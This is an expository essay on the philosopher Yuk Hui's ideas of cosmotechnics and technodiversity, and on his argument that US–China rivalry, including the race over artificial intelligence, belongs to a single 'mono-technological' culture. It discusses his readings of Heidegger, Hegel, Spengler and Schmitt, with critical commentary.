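# Yuk Hui on US–China technological competition and the geopolitics of AI

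## Hui's idea of technology and why he places China and the West on one path

The philosopher Yuk Hui argues that the United States and China are competing over a single kind of technology, which both pursue for the same ends. On this view, the kind of technology would stay the same even if China overtook the United States. Hui calls for "planetary thinking" instead of this race, meaning political thought that goes beyond the nation-state and aims at different kinds of technology.

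Hui grew up in Hong Kong under British rule, in a family that specialized in Chinese medicine. He trained as a computer engineer at the University of Hong Kong and then took a doctorate in philosophy at Goldsmiths in London, where he was a student of the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler (Romero Contreras 2025, *Técnica, individuación y mediación*). He later worked in France and Germany. "I am an Asian, but I am also a European," he told the Brazilian philosopher Jelson Oliveira in *Entrevista com Yuk Hui* (2021). When Perera and Koh interviewed him for *Placing Technology* (2024), he held the Chair of Human Conditions at Erasmus University Rotterdam. His book *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) sets out his concepts. Two essays in the journal e-flux, *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017) and *For a Planetary Thinking* (2020), apply them to world politics,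 and *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) deals with the state. He has also given many interviews, in which he tends to be blunter than in his books.

### One technology or many

Whether China and the West share one kind of technology depends on whether there is more than one kind. In 2017 Hui framed this problem as an antinomy, Kant's term for two opposed statements that both seem well grounded. The thesis is that technology is a human universal, in the sense that people everywhere extend their bodies with tools and store memory outside their heads. The antithesis is that technology is not universal and there are many technologies, because a particular cosmology, a culture's picture of the order of the world, enables and limits each one in ways that go beyond usefulness.

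The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, whom Hui discusses at length in the 2016 book, is a strong advocate of the thesis. He separated technical tendencies, which he thought necessary, from technical facts, which depend on circumstance. The invention of the wheel is a tendency, for example, while whether the wheel has spokes is a fact. On this account, a people's surroundings explain whatever differences remain. Hui thinks surroundings explain too little. He accepts that tools extend the body, but denies that every culture has perceived and reflected on them in the same way, or that philosophy can assume everyone shares its own concept of technics, which was formed in Greece. So both halves of the antinomy can be true if the thesis is about the activity of making and the antithesis is about how people understand that activity and its purpose.

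Hui calls technology seen from this second side cosmotechnics, which he defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". When people make things, they join their picture of the world to their idea of how to live in it. He gives the example of Chinese medicine, whose practitioners describe the body in terms from Chinese cosmology, such as yin and yang and the five phases. Hui argues that modern Western technology is also a form of cosmotechnics, because it has its own cosmology, in which culture is opposed to nature and the cosmos is a stock of resources to exploit.

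For China, Hui uses two old categories, Qi (a tool or utensil) and Dao (the way). This Qi is a different word from the qi that means energy. The story of the butcher Pao Ding, in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, shows how the two belong together. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendon and needs one every year. Pao Ding's knife is still sharp after nineteen years because he has learned the way through the animal and slides the blade along the gaps. A duke who hears him explain this says he now knows how to live. Hui concludes that for Pao Ding, perfection comes from Dao and could not come from a better tool or more skill.

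Hui warns that this is only one example from antiquity. Pao Ding's knife is also an ordinary knife, so the story gives a distinctive standard for using a tool well but doesn't show that this standard ever led anyone to make a different sort of tool.

Hui draws the contrast with modern technology as the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described it. Heidegger called its essence *Gestell*, or "enframing", a relation to the world in which everything counts as a resource to be measured, calculated and used. Hui finds it in food delivery, where the platform uses data to monitor and punish the rider, who will risk a traffic accident to avoid a penalty and who suffers more from damage to the bicycle than to the body. Enframing is useful for the argument about China because it identifies a kind of technology by what happens to people and things under it, regardless of the maker's nationality.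 Delivery platforms in Shanghai and Chicago would belong to the same kind.

Hui disagrees with Heidegger on one point. Heidegger recognized only Greek craft and modern technology, and in the conversation with Oliveira, Hui asked where ancient Indian, Chinese or Amazonian technology would fit.

### How China came onto the path

Hui dates the decisive turn to the two Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, in which British forces defeated the Qing dynasty. Chinese reformers blamed the defeat largely on a lack of technology and set out to import it. In the self-strengthening movement of 1861 to 1895, they intended to keep Chinese thought intact and use Western machines to serve it. Hui calls their belief that a civilization's mind could stay separate from its instruments "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from body. In a 2017 interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, *Philosophy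 of Technology in China*, he said that the plan had the opposite effect, with technology becoming the driving force and carrying Chinese thought away with it.

In his 2020 essay, Hui takes up a remark by the British historian Arnold Toynbee, who had already noticed the error. According to Toynbee, the peoples of the Far East refused the Europeans in the sixteenth century, when they wanted to export their religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth century the Europeans exported only technology, and Asian countries took it for a neutral force that their own thought could master. According to the Kirkus review of his book *The World and the West*, Toynbee's wider lesson was that Western techniques unavoidably brought the deeper elements of Western culture with them.

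This broad remark about half a continent over three centuries explains why the reformers thought the import safe. Hui relies on later events for his further claim that the import remade Chinese thought. He described to Lovink three waves of modernization: self-strengthening, the May Fourth movement of 1919, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. He regards the Cultural Revolution as an extreme form of Westernization because of its intensive industrialization, even though China was more or less isolated at the time. He calls Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy afterwards, "a great accelerationist". Marxism helped the process along. Friedrich Engels had put tool-making at the origin of the human species, and the party's thinkers, following him, assumed that technology was the same everywhere and saw no reason to ask about a Chinese kind. The strongest evidence may be a 1957 slogan of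 Mao Zedong's, quoted in Hui's book, that China was to catch up with the United Kingdom and outstrip the United States, since a country can only catch up with others that are on the same path.

Hui calls that track the global time-axis, a single line of progress from premodern to modern to postmodern on which every country is ahead of or behind others. Lovink, introducing the interview, quotes him as saying that China is "on the same technological time-axis as the West" while Chinese thought still lags behind. Since Hui wants to abandon this line altogether, he most likely means that Chinese thought lags behind China's own technology. Lovink later asked whether there could be Chinese technology without Chinese thought, and Hui answered that this is what exists now.

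Because Hui dislikes the single line, he also disagrees with scholars who look for an "Asian modernity" or "multiple modernities". He thinks they accept the European standard even as they resist it. *On the Persistence of the Non-Modern*, his essay for the art journal Afterall, distinguishes modernity, a break in ways of knowing that began in sixteenth-century Europe, from modernization, the process that made those ways of knowing universal. By this distinction, China modernized without going through the European break, acquiring the results and goals without taking part in the long dispute that produced them.

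Lovink raised two objections that bear on the comparison with the United States. The first was that the copying industries of Japan, Korea and China might work like Teflon, so that a society takes in foreign technology but the foreign values do not stick. Hui thought it "delicate if not dangerous" to imagine such a coating, and pointed again to the failure of the self-strengthening reformers. The second was that the internet had not brought Western-style democracy, so a technology's effects seem hard to predict and can go in many directions. Hui replied that people often excuse a technology because of its side benefits and never confront its main purposes. Facebook's problems remain, for example, even though activists can use it to organize.

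The second reply is better because it places the supposed sameness in a system's functions and purposes rather than in its political results. But it leaves much of Lovink's objection unanswered. If the same network can serve an election campaign in one country and a censor in another, a citizen of either may reasonably care more about that difference than about the shared design.

### Different gadgets and different technologies

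In 2020 Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, asked Hui what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, adding that its main manifestations so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. In his answer, published in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Hui did not accept these as signs of a separate Chinese path. He said that a better algorithm for China's social credit system and better 5G equipment would both contribute to "the mono-technological culture of the present". Hui groups even the social credit system, which is closely tied to the politics of one state, with everyone else's technology, because what matters to him is whether the framework of "progress" behind it has changed.

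Hui uses "technodiversity" to mean a plurality of technologies that rest on different ways of knowing and serve different ends. A greater variety of products is not enough. In Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking* (2021), the interviewer suggested that behind the variety of gadgets and systems lies a "technological monoculture" of shared devices and a shared mindset. Hui agreed, and added that the logic of technology had changed little since the industrial revolution. He identified that logic with what the sociologist Max Weber and others called rationalization, the use of calculation to control one's surroundings. Hui's own phrase, which he used with Gardels and Oliveira, is "mono-technological culture".

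In the 2020 essay, Hui argues that biodiversity and the diversity of ways of thinking (noodiversity) depend on technodiversity, because people with only one technology have only one way of dealing with the rest of nature. He also says that the task is to create diversity, and that preserving what is left is not enough.

Hui gives fewer concrete cases. The literary scholar Bryan Norton complains of this in *Technology After Hegemony* (2022), a review of Hui's *Art and Cosmotechnics*, but he found a useful one in Hui's first book, *On the Existence of Digital Objects*. At a workshop of the consortium that sets standards for the web, a European programmer proposed ordering all objects on the model of a family tree. Participants from China and Japan pointed out that their languages have multiple characters for relatives on the father's and the mother's side, which the model would handle badly.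 The example is small, but it goes further than Pao Ding's knife because a difference in how people see the world would change what the engineers build.

Hui discussed a larger case with Perera and Koh. In 2023, a Brazilian organization had approached him, concerned that Elon Musk's satellite service Starlink had brought the internet to Indigenous people in the Amazon rainforest, who could now shop online like anyone else. Hui asked whether they might use other social networks or organize their community in other ways, but he had no alternative to offer.

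### The charge of essentialism

Norton raises the concern that Hui, by tying technologies to cultures, gives each culture a fixed nature. In *Art and Cosmotechnics*, Hui contrasts a Western logic of discontinuity, which he traces to Greek tragedy, with a Chinese logic in which opposites remain continuous and in harmony. Norton writes that Hui's phrasing sometimes seems to fall back on an essentializing understanding of identity, and he wonders how the project can avoid producing new forms of cultural essentialism. He still values it as a search for a way out of both universalism and tribalism.

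Hui complained to Perera and Koh that people often see a book about China and technology and decide that he must be a Chinese nationalist or a "Sino-futurist", someone who sees the future as Chinese. He told Kunstkritikk that when he speaks of Chinese thought, he starts from a locality, finds where its tradition is incompatible with modern technology, and tries to draw new thinking from the clash. His model, borrowed from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, is the formation of a crystal. A saturated solution is full of tension until it passes a threshold, and then a new structure spreads through it. Locality in this sense does not mean refusing change or seeking a "homecoming", as he told Gardels in the Noema interview.

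Hui has his own reasons for not calling for a return to tradition. The philosophers of Japan's Kyoto School also wanted to overcome Western modernity from an Eastern starting point, and their project ended in fascism and imperialism during the Second World War. Hui told Lovink that tradition has to be "desubstantialized", meaning no longer treated as a fixed possession of a people. In the 2017 essay, he distinguishes his work on this ground from that of the traditionalists René Guénon and Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian thinker who uses the language of pluralism for his own political ends. Hui also sees a danger in plain relativism. He told Perera and Koh that a state that abuses women can call the abuse its culture and tell outsiders not to intervene.

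All this settles what Hui intends, but it does less to justify how he describes China and the West. He told Gardels that Western medicine treats the body mechanistically while Chinese medicine fosters harmony within it, and that Chinese thought is basically relational while Western thought is about substance, though he admitted the risk of oversimplifying. Yet he later told Perera and Koh that the opposition between an organic East and a mechanistic West entered Chinese thought only in the early twentieth century, through Chinese intellectuals and sinologists, and he gave the theory of medicine as an example. If that is right, one of his favourite illustrations of an old Chinese cosmotechnics is partly a product of the encounter with Europe. This is consistent with his remark to Oliveira that tradition is never static and is always under negotiation, but it fits badly with the tidy contrasts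 he drew for Gardels.

This criticism mainly weakens his hope that Chinese tradition can help to produce another kind of technology. His claim about the present requires only that the race to catch up sets the purposes of the technology China now builds, whether or not there is a Chinese essence. Mao's slogan is better evidence for this claim than anything in the *Zhuangzi*.

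## 2017 to 2020: why a new leading power would not change the competition

Hui doubts that China would choose new purposes for its technology after catching up, even if the race to catch up sets those purposes now. In essays for e-flux between 2017 and 2020, he described a West losing control of a process it had started, and rivals who wanted to take its place in that process without changing it.

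### One-sided globalization and its mourners

*On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (Hui, 2017) begins with the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, a PayPal founder and member of Donald Trump's transition team. In a paper for a 2004 conference, Thiel wrote that the attacks of 11 September 2001 marked the failure of the Enlightenment's heritage, and asked whether there was a way to "fortify the modern West without destroying it altogether". Hui groups him with the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, and the British philosopher Nick Land. These "neoreactionaries" blame democracy and equality for the weakness of the West, and Yarvin wants to run the state as a business.

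Hui thinks the neoreactionaries suffer from what Hegel called unhappy consciousness, which *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (Hui, 2025) defines as "an awareness of a contradiction without knowing how to overcome it". Hegel's example is a believer who places everything essential in a God beyond human reach and feels the gap but cannot think it through. The neoreactionaries likewise feel that the Enlightenment made the West both rich and vulnerable, but they do not think this contradiction through.

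Hui locates the contradiction in globalization. For centuries it ran mostly one way, as technologically stronger powers exported their knowledge and values to weaker ones and eroded their cultures. Leroi-Gourhan had compared a people's technical surroundings to a membrane between inside and outside. Hui thinks non-Western countries have practically lost this membrane. The most significant one left is probably China's internet firewall, which he says China could build only because of Silicon Valley. But as military and industrial technology in the global south caught up, the West began to lose the privilege that one-way globalization had given it.

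Hui's evidence for this shift is rather impressionistic. He mentions that Shanghai is no cheaper than New York, that Trump accuses China of stealing jobs, and that Chinese families run many bars in Barcelona's suburbs. His account of the neoreactionaries' mood is better supported because he quotes one of them, Land, who wrote in the 1990s that a "sino-pacific boom" would crash the existing world system and set off panic in Europe and America.

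Land also admires Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore, where he sees people giving up politics for productivity. Hui considers this a fantasy that a detached observer projects onto Asian cities. A Chinese lead need hardly disturb such an observer, because he hopes China will carry out his programme faster than the West can.

Thiel wrote that "competition is for losers" and that a business should aim for monopoly. Hui found it ironic that the politics Thiel supported led directly to a competition to reach the "technological singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Hui called this race a major battlefield and wrote that the threat of war had "never been so imminent", a claim that is hard to accept given the Cuban missile crisis. He did not reject superintelligence altogether, but he wanted people to stop treating it as an inevitable result of technology.

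Seven months later, in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui concluded that a new world politics must not be "a continuation of this same sort of geopolitics with a slightly different power configuration", in which China or Russia takes the place of the United States. He also discussed Immanuel Kant, who in 1795 expected the spirit of trade to eventually take hold of every people and make war impossible. Kant also thought China and Japan were wise to restrict European visitors. According to Hui, Kant could not foresee that superior technology would let the West defeat both countries, or that contact would bring "wars and more wars".

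Hui's evidence that states now compete in this way is a remark by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports that Putin was giving a talk to open the Russian school year on 1 September 2017. Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the world if it came to lead. Hui omits the warning and the promise both times he uses the remark. Putin gave up nothing by making this promise, since Russia did not lead. His worry about a monopoly supports Hui's case, because a government that fears someone else's monopoly has a reason to keep racing even if it does not want to rule anyone.

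### Spengler's complaint

In his 2018 Atlantic article *How the Enlightenment Ends*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights, which a new technology then spread, but that the order had since reversed. Artificial intelligence, he wrote, is a potentially dominating technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, replied that the Enlightenment had not ended. He argued that countries that adopt modern technology also adopt its way of reasoning, and so continue the Enlightenment whatever their governments think of Enlightenment philosophy.

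Hui also asks why such an article should end by calling on the United States to make AI research an immediate national priority. The question is a little unfair, because Kissinger wanted a high priority "above all, from the point of view of relating AI to humanistic traditions", and proposed a commission of eminent thinkers. But he introduced the proposal by observing that other countries had already made AI a major national project, so competition was still part of his argument.

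Kissinger wrote his Harvard honors thesis partly on Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, and Hui turns to Spengler for the background to the rivalry. In *Man and Technics* (1931), Spengler complained that the "white" peoples had made a decisive mistake at the end of the nineteenth century. Flattered by the admiration of Indians and Japanese, they taught their technical knowledge to everyone instead of keeping it to themselves. Japan then defeated Russia in the war of 1904–5 with a technical superiority from which its former teachers could learn.

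Hui doesn't share Spengler's view that knowledge is the property of a race, but he takes a dilemma from the passage. By exporting its technology, Europe drew all other countries onto its own line of progress, but it also gave up its monopoly and exposed itself to competition from them. Hui's present-day example is Shenzhen, "China's Silicon Valley", which he considers one of the craziest urban experiments in the world. He sees the East outstripping the West in digital innovation and automation, and insists that this is not a break with the Enlightenment.

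Japan may be the better example, though Hui's discussion of it ends with its victory in the war. Five years later, Japan annexed Korea, and it went on to build an empire much like those of the powers it had learned from. The leading power in East Asia changed, and colonial rule spread to a country that Europeans had never colonized. One case can't show that every new leading power behaves this way, but Hui expects this outcome when the newcomer has adopted the earlier powers' goals along with their technology.

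Spengler saw war as a way out, and the Kyoto School philosophers proposed total war as a means of overcoming modernity. Hui asks whether competition over AI and space technology could become the condition for another such war. He doesn't answer the question or explain how competition between laboratories would lead to fighting.

### The country that slows down

Anyone who tells a country to leave the race has to say what happens to it afterwards. Hui acknowledges that if China or Russia slowed their pace of innovation, "they would lose their competitive edge", and he cites Putin's remark again in support. In any case, he doesn't support slowing down, which the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa proposes.

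Hui also doesn't think that simply speeding up technological development is the answer. Some on the left hope that faster technological development will push capitalism to collapse. Hui compares them with Henri de Saint-Simon, the early French socialist, who expected faster industrialization and better transport networks to make socialism possible by distributing goods more evenly. But a good rail network may have the opposite effect, because it also distributes capital more efficiently. Hui thinks greater bandwidth and storage had a similar effect in China, where they gave rise to social credit systems that stabilized the existing order.

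Hui's own answer draws on school physics. Acceleration is the change in velocity over time, and velocity has a direction as well as a size, so a runner who turns from east to north accelerates even if their speed stays the same. Hui asks why technology could not accelerate in this sense, by taking a new direction.

The comparison shows that a critic of the race need not oppose technology or want less of it. Hui says that he does not refuse AI or machine learning, and that he wants to "reappropriate" modern technology for other ends. But the comparison is a much weaker answer to a competitor worried about falling behind. If one runner turns fully north while a second keeps going east at 10 m/s, the second gains 10 metres on the eastward course every second, exactly as if the first had stopped. If east stands for the ability to win a war, the second runner has no reason to care how fast the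 first is going north.

A country that only partly changed direction would fall behind more slowly. A runner who goes 8 m/s east and 6 m/s north has a speed of 10 m/s, and falls behind a rival running due east at the same speed by only 2 metres a second. Perhaps Hui would accept this kind of change, since he wants to keep modern technology but change its frame. He would then have to say which capabilities a country must keep up with and which it can safely give up, and he doesn't.

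Hui could reply that the direction of the competition matters only because everyone has agreed to measure progress along it. He asks who can escape the competition when people identify a single line of technology with "the progress of humanity", which suggests that the pressure would ease if they stopped. That seems plausible for prestige and some consumer goods, but it fails for weapons, as the history he recounts shows. The Qing dynasty lost the Opium Wars because the British had better guns, not because it believed in the European idea of progress. Chinese reformers set out to catch up only after those defeats.

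In an interview from about 2020, Anders Dunker told Hui that resisting technological change means lagging behind, and asked whether there was any viable alternative. He had already cited Japan, which by his account kept out guns for over 200 years and modernized only after American warships forced it to open to trade. Hui answered that one could step back from the idea of a single technology advancing through stages and see many technologies, each belonging to a local system of knowledge.

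Hui's example was his father's pharmacy in Hong Kong. He said that Chinese medicine has relied on a different theory of knowledge for 2,000 years, yet people in Hong Kong long ranked it below Western medicine and health insurance would not pay for it. He did not claim that it was better. A cancer patient, he said, might need immediate surgery to remove the tumour and could use Chinese medicine afterwards to recover strength.

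This is a sensible account of how two kinds of technology can coexist, but medicine is an easy case because choosing herbal medicine over surgery doesn't leave a patient open to attack. The objection applies when one side can use its technology against the other. In those cases, Hui's change of direction restates the goal without giving a safe way to reach it.

### An impasse

In *One Hundred Years of Crisis*, written in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, Hui (2020) comes close to conceding this. He writes that competition within a single technological culture uses up the earth's resources and keeps every player from taking a different path. He calls the result an impasse, because "one cannot easily withdraw from such competition for fear of being surpassed by others". He compares the competitors to the seafarers in Nietzsche's *The Gay Science*, who leave their land for good to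 pursue the infinite and discover in mid-ocean that the infinite is not a destination.

When the pandemic began, Chinese officials tried to silence news of the outbreak, while governments elsewhere put off travel restrictions and airport screening because these would hurt tourism. Hui sees the same economic logic in both responses, and thinks the contrast commentators drew between Asian authoritarianism and Western liberalism was misleading. He claims that modern states have no interest beyond economic growth and military expansion, at least until a humanitarian crisis arrives. That exception is large, because by the time he published, many governments had closed much of their economies to slow the virus. His examples show only that different kinds of governments can delay for the same reason.

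He also says the United States and China compete through "infospheres", the networks of platforms and infrastructure that a power uses to spread and control information. The United States has used Silicon Valley's technology to reach most of the world's population. China has built its own vast infosphere behind its firewalls and extends it through its networks in Africa and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure abroad. The United States responded by blocking the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, in the name of security and intellectual property.

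Hui suggests that building infospheres could be a way to create technodiversity. He has in mind new social networks, collaboration tools and digital institutions such as online universities, based on other ways of knowing. People would build these across borders, without waiting for their governments. He can hardly mean the existing American and Chinese infospheres, because he ends by asking people to do more than use "Facebook, Twitter, or WeChat", which groups the Chinese app with the American ones.

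Game theorists would call his impasse a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The usual remedy is an agreement that each side can check, but Hui has little faith in the bodies that might oversee one. He calls international organizations "effectively puppets of global powers", and he thinks the World Health Organization did almost nothing useful to stop the virus spreading. He mentions the Japanese philosopher Kōjin Karatani's idea that states might one day give up their sovereignty as a gift, but Karatani thought this would probably take a third world war. That leaves scholars and engineers to take the initiative, but their new networks could be valuable and still give no government a reason to stop racing. The difficulty remained in 2024, when Hui published his book on the state. Tan, in *Review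 of Yuk Hui’s Machine and Sovereignty*, asks what could make planetary thinking possible given nation-states' "iron-grip" on politics.

### Lord and bondsman

In *For a Planetary Thinking* (December 2020), Hui made his fullest argument that a new leader would not change the competition, adding Hegel's dialectic of lord and bondsman. He refers readers to his first essay of 2017 for this argument, but in that essay he wrote only about unhappy consciousness.

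In Hegel's story, two people each want the other to recognize them as free. They fight, and the one who gives in becomes the bondsman and works for the other, the lord. The lord has recognition, but it comes from someone he doesn't regard as free, so it is worth little to him. He also comes to depend on the bondsman's labour. The bondsman, meanwhile, sees evidence of his own independence in the things he makes.

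Hui casts the Western powers as lords and the countries that serve as their factories and markets as bondsmen. He seems to have China mainly in mind, since he speaks of overdependence on "a particular country as both factory and market". The bondsman's desire for recognition takes the form of nationalism, and it satisfies this desire through labour and technology until the lord has more to fear from a break than the bondsman does. The lord then recognises its dependence, closes its borders to some trade and tries to become less dependent, so as to make the bondsman subordinate again.

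At this stage the two sides switch positions. The bondsman countries call for open markets and accuse the lords of betraying globalization, while the lords lose the benefits they had enjoyed for a century. This part of the account has held up well. In 2025 Hui could point out that the United States wanted to decouple its economy from China's and that China was defending free trade, a reversal few people would have imagined in the 1990s.

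In Hegel, such a conflict ends in reconciliation, or *Versöhnung*. Hui hears *Sohn*, "son", in the German word and concludes that one side will have to accept the other as its father. This is wordplay, since *Versöhnung* comes from *Sühne*, "atonement". He argues that the dialectic changes only the configuration of power, not its nature, whichever side becomes the son. If the bondsman wins, it wins as the champion of the open market, and materials, energy and labour are mobilized even more intensively over the whole earth.

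Hui supports this claim with a remark about Marxism. The bourgeoisie replaced the feudal lords, but Marxists found that they had to abolish bourgeois society too, so the bourgeoisie's victory had not ended domination. He adds that the victory of the proletariat does not go beyond its own domination either. This shows that domination can survive a change of rulers, but it does not show that the change is unimportant. Life in a factory town was different from life as a serf on a feudal estate, and Marx himself thought bourgeois society a great advance on feudalism.

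Hegel did not expect the lord and bondsman simply to swap roles. According to Cambridge Blog, he placed slavery in a stage of history before states formed, and held that legal relations between equal persons must replace it. He also did not describe capital and labour as lord and bondsman, so Hui is using a later, Marxist version of the story. Hegel's version allows a third outcome, in which neither party is lord because both are subject to the same law.

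Hui never considers this outcome for the United States and China. He could have defended the omission with Hegel's own view that no judge stands above states and that treaties last only as long as the parties want them to. On that view, two great powers are still in roughly the same position as the lord and the bondsman before there was any law.

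## Machine and Sovereignty, 2024: the case against a world of rival blocs

In *Machine and Sovereignty*, his longest work on politics, Hui (2024) argues that competing nation-states are not the last stage of political history, and that competing blocs would only repeat their faults. He wrote much of the book during the pandemic, after moving from Europe to Hong Kong. In the preface, he calls Hegel, who justified the nation-state, and the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who justified the bloc, his "philosophical adversaries". He wants to get beyond both, and he begins to part from Hegel over the belief that no judge stands above states.

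The book starts from three premises:

- People need a new language of coexistence that goes beyond nation-states and their variations.
- Political forms such as the city-state, the empire and the nation-state are technological phenomena.
- Each political form has a matching theory of knowledge that makes it look rational.

When Hui calls political forms technological, he means that the state is itself a kind of machine, not only that governments use tools. He follows the American historian Lewis Mumford, who described ancient kingdoms such as Egypt as "megamachines" that rulers assembled from labourers, soldiers and officials. On this view, politics and technology are not separate spheres. Hui (2025), in *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty*, therefore has little interest in an ethics for each new product, such as a better way for Amazon's Alexa to talk to children.

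Hui calls the theory of knowledge behind a megamachine its political epistemology. In the seventeenth century, philosophers explained nature as a mechanism, and Hobbes described the state as one. Hui links this model to absolute monarchy. In the late eighteenth century, Kant and others turned to the organism, whose parts sustain one another and the whole. A more recent model comes from physics. After the Berlin Wall fell, people praised free-market societies as open systems and dismissed authoritarian communist ones as closed. Hui calls this the "thermodynamic ideology". He thinks the East could not then resist the demand for open markets, but has since returned with "fierce technological competition" and an ideological war.

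These pairings are suggestive, but a resemblance between a theory of nature and a form of government doesn't show that the theory keeps the government in place, since absolute monarchs also had armies and tax collectors to maintain their rule.

### An organism with enemies

Hui's discussion of the nation-state draws mainly on Hegel's *Outlines of the Philosophy of Right* (1820). Hegel saw that people in a market society pursue private interests that often conflict. He thought the state could unite these people through its constitution and institutions, which depend on one another as organs do. The young Marx complained that Hegel couldn't say how the organism of a state differs from that of an animal. Hui replies that an animal is already organized, while a state has organization as a goal.

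According to Hui, Hegel gave the inside of the state an organic order but left its dealings with other states at "a straightforward friend–enemy relation". Kant had gone further, hoping that trade would make states depend on one another like parts of a body. In *Máquina y Soberanía*, a review of the Spanish edition, Blaustein (2026) quotes Hui's objection that Hegel uses the state to overcome individualism and then makes the state an individual.

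Hui overstates this a little. Hegel thought that states at war still recognize each other as states and should fight in a way that leaves peace possible, for example by respecting envoys. But this restraint depends on the will of each state, so two great powers can recognize each other fully and still prepare to fight.

Hui treats the state as a stage in the history of planetary thinking, not as its opposite. Blaustein explains that Hui adds the planetary as a fourth level above Hegel's family, civil society and state. The state overcame the private interests of its citizens, and planetary thinking should in turn overcome the interests of states. Hui also rejects the claim that the state is dead. The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri had argued that global capitalism was displacing sovereignty, and in a 2016 debate Roberto Esposito answered that national governments had rescued the banks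 after the financial crisis. Hui defends neither man, but he thinks the pandemic showed that the state was never withering away.

De Boer (2025), in *Technology and the Task of Planetary Thought*, nevertheless reads *Machine and Sovereignty* as describing states that no longer govern and merely receive the effects of global technology and climate change. The two views are compatible if a state can have power over its citizens but little over the systems it relies on. In the book's chapter on war, Hui writes that officials lack the specialist knowledge to redirect these systems. When they try, the results can be absurd, as when keyword censorship blocks politicians' own opinions. States then interrupt the economic order to keep their power, and Hui sees the present retreat from globalization as a consequence. This explanation doesn't depend on the relation between lord and bondsman that he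 used in his 2020 essay.

### Schmitt's large spaces

Schmitt defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception, an emergency in which a ruler may override the law. He thought the age of the nation-state was ending, and he distrusted anyone who claimed to speak for humanity, above all the United States. He proposed the *Großraum*, or "large space", a bloc led by one power in which outside powers must not interfere. With several such blocs, no single power could impose its values on the whole world.

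The idea also fits Hui's premise that political forms are technological. Schmitt traced the word to industry around 1900, when energy and electricity networks joined small areas into large ones. Later, aircraft could cross several countries in a couple of hours, which made their borders look less important.

Schmitt was also a legal theorist of the Third Reich and justified its rule. Hui says so plainly, but considers it "philosophically insufficient" to reject all of Schmitt's thought on that ground. He would rather find where the theory fails. His examples suggest a more practical reason to study it, which is that others have kept using it. Thinkers of the Kyoto School borrowed the Großraum to describe the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, Japan's name for its wartime empire. Aleksandr Dugin, whose traditionalism Hui had rejected in 2017, built it into his plan for a Eurasian bloc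 stretching from Siberia to Taiwan. Hui notes that this plan has since served to justify Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Hui objects that a Großraum is only an enlarged state. Blaustein describes Schmitt's order as one in which life is uniform within each bloc but differs between blocs. Such a world has several centres, but each can impose one way of life on everyone within its reach. Hui grants that a multipolar world with a Eurasian bloc is "an intuitive solution" to current conflicts, but suspects it is merely an ideology. Schmitt opposed American universalism without explaining what would keep his own blocs diverse.

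A rule that outsiders must stay out of a bloc protects the leading power, but a smaller country that this power claims as its own, such as Ukraine, loses the right to call for help.

### More poles, the same politics

On this argument, neither a world of two great powers nor a world of several would end the rivalry between the United States and China. Hui writes that a bipolar or multipolar order "does not change the nature of politics" and would change only who has more power and more control over resources and the world market. He draws on Hegel and then Schmitt. Nation-states treat one another as rivals, and a bloc is a nation-state on a larger scale, so the rivalry would continue between an American and a Chinese bloc. Blaustein reports that Hui regards China's Belt and Road Initiative as a new Großraum, in which China gives resources and technology in return for power and control. Hui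 calls this "giving colonialism", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Alexandre Kojève.

This is a better argument than the one about lord and bondsman, because it doesn't require two modern countries to fit Hegel's account. But two arrangements can have the same nature and still differ in how many people die under them. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, while the several great powers of Europe did in 1914. Hui doesn't compare how likely bipolar and multipolar orders are to end in war, which anyone choosing between them would want to know.

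In 2019 Hui asked whether competition over AI could lead to total war, without saying how. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he turns to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought of machines as artificial organs. In a 1914 speech, Bergson said that humanity had made more tools in fifty years than in the thousands of years before, and that its soul had not kept pace with this sudden growth of its body. Hui concludes that wars arise when societies cannot absorb the new organs they have made. On this account, the number of great powers matters much less than the speed and uniformity of their technology.

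Bergson's theory may help explain why industrial wars are so destructive, but it doesn't explain who fights whom. Britain industrialized before Germany, yet Bergson used the phrase "scientific barbarity" only for the Germans.

### Three kinds of diversity

Nation-states once represented difference, because each had its own language, customs and culture. Hui thinks they do this badly now that the culture industry is global and ChatGPT may remove the need to learn foreign languages. His alternative, sketched in 2020 and developed in the book, is a "matrix" of biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity.

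Biodiversity comes first in the explanation because it is always local. A pesticide that is beneficial in one place can be disastrous in another. People who live with particular plants and animals build up knowledge about them, which is part of noodiversity. Hui quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who thought there could be an Ecuadorian or a Kenyan biology if each concentrated on what was unique in its local life. But knowledge survives only if people keep it in writing, tools and daily routines. If farmers everywhere adopt one system of digital agriculture, whatever they know that the system cannot record will gradually die out, and so may the species that depended on that knowledge. Hui therefore makes technodiversity the basis for the other two.

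Hui acknowledges that plants and animals quickly occupied the abandoned buildings after the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is awkward for his argument, because wildlife recovered there without help from technology, diverse or otherwise. He answers that biodiversity is a meaningful aim only where people and other species have to live together. For the same reason, he calls Wilson's proposal to set aside half the planet as a reserve insufficient but not wrong.

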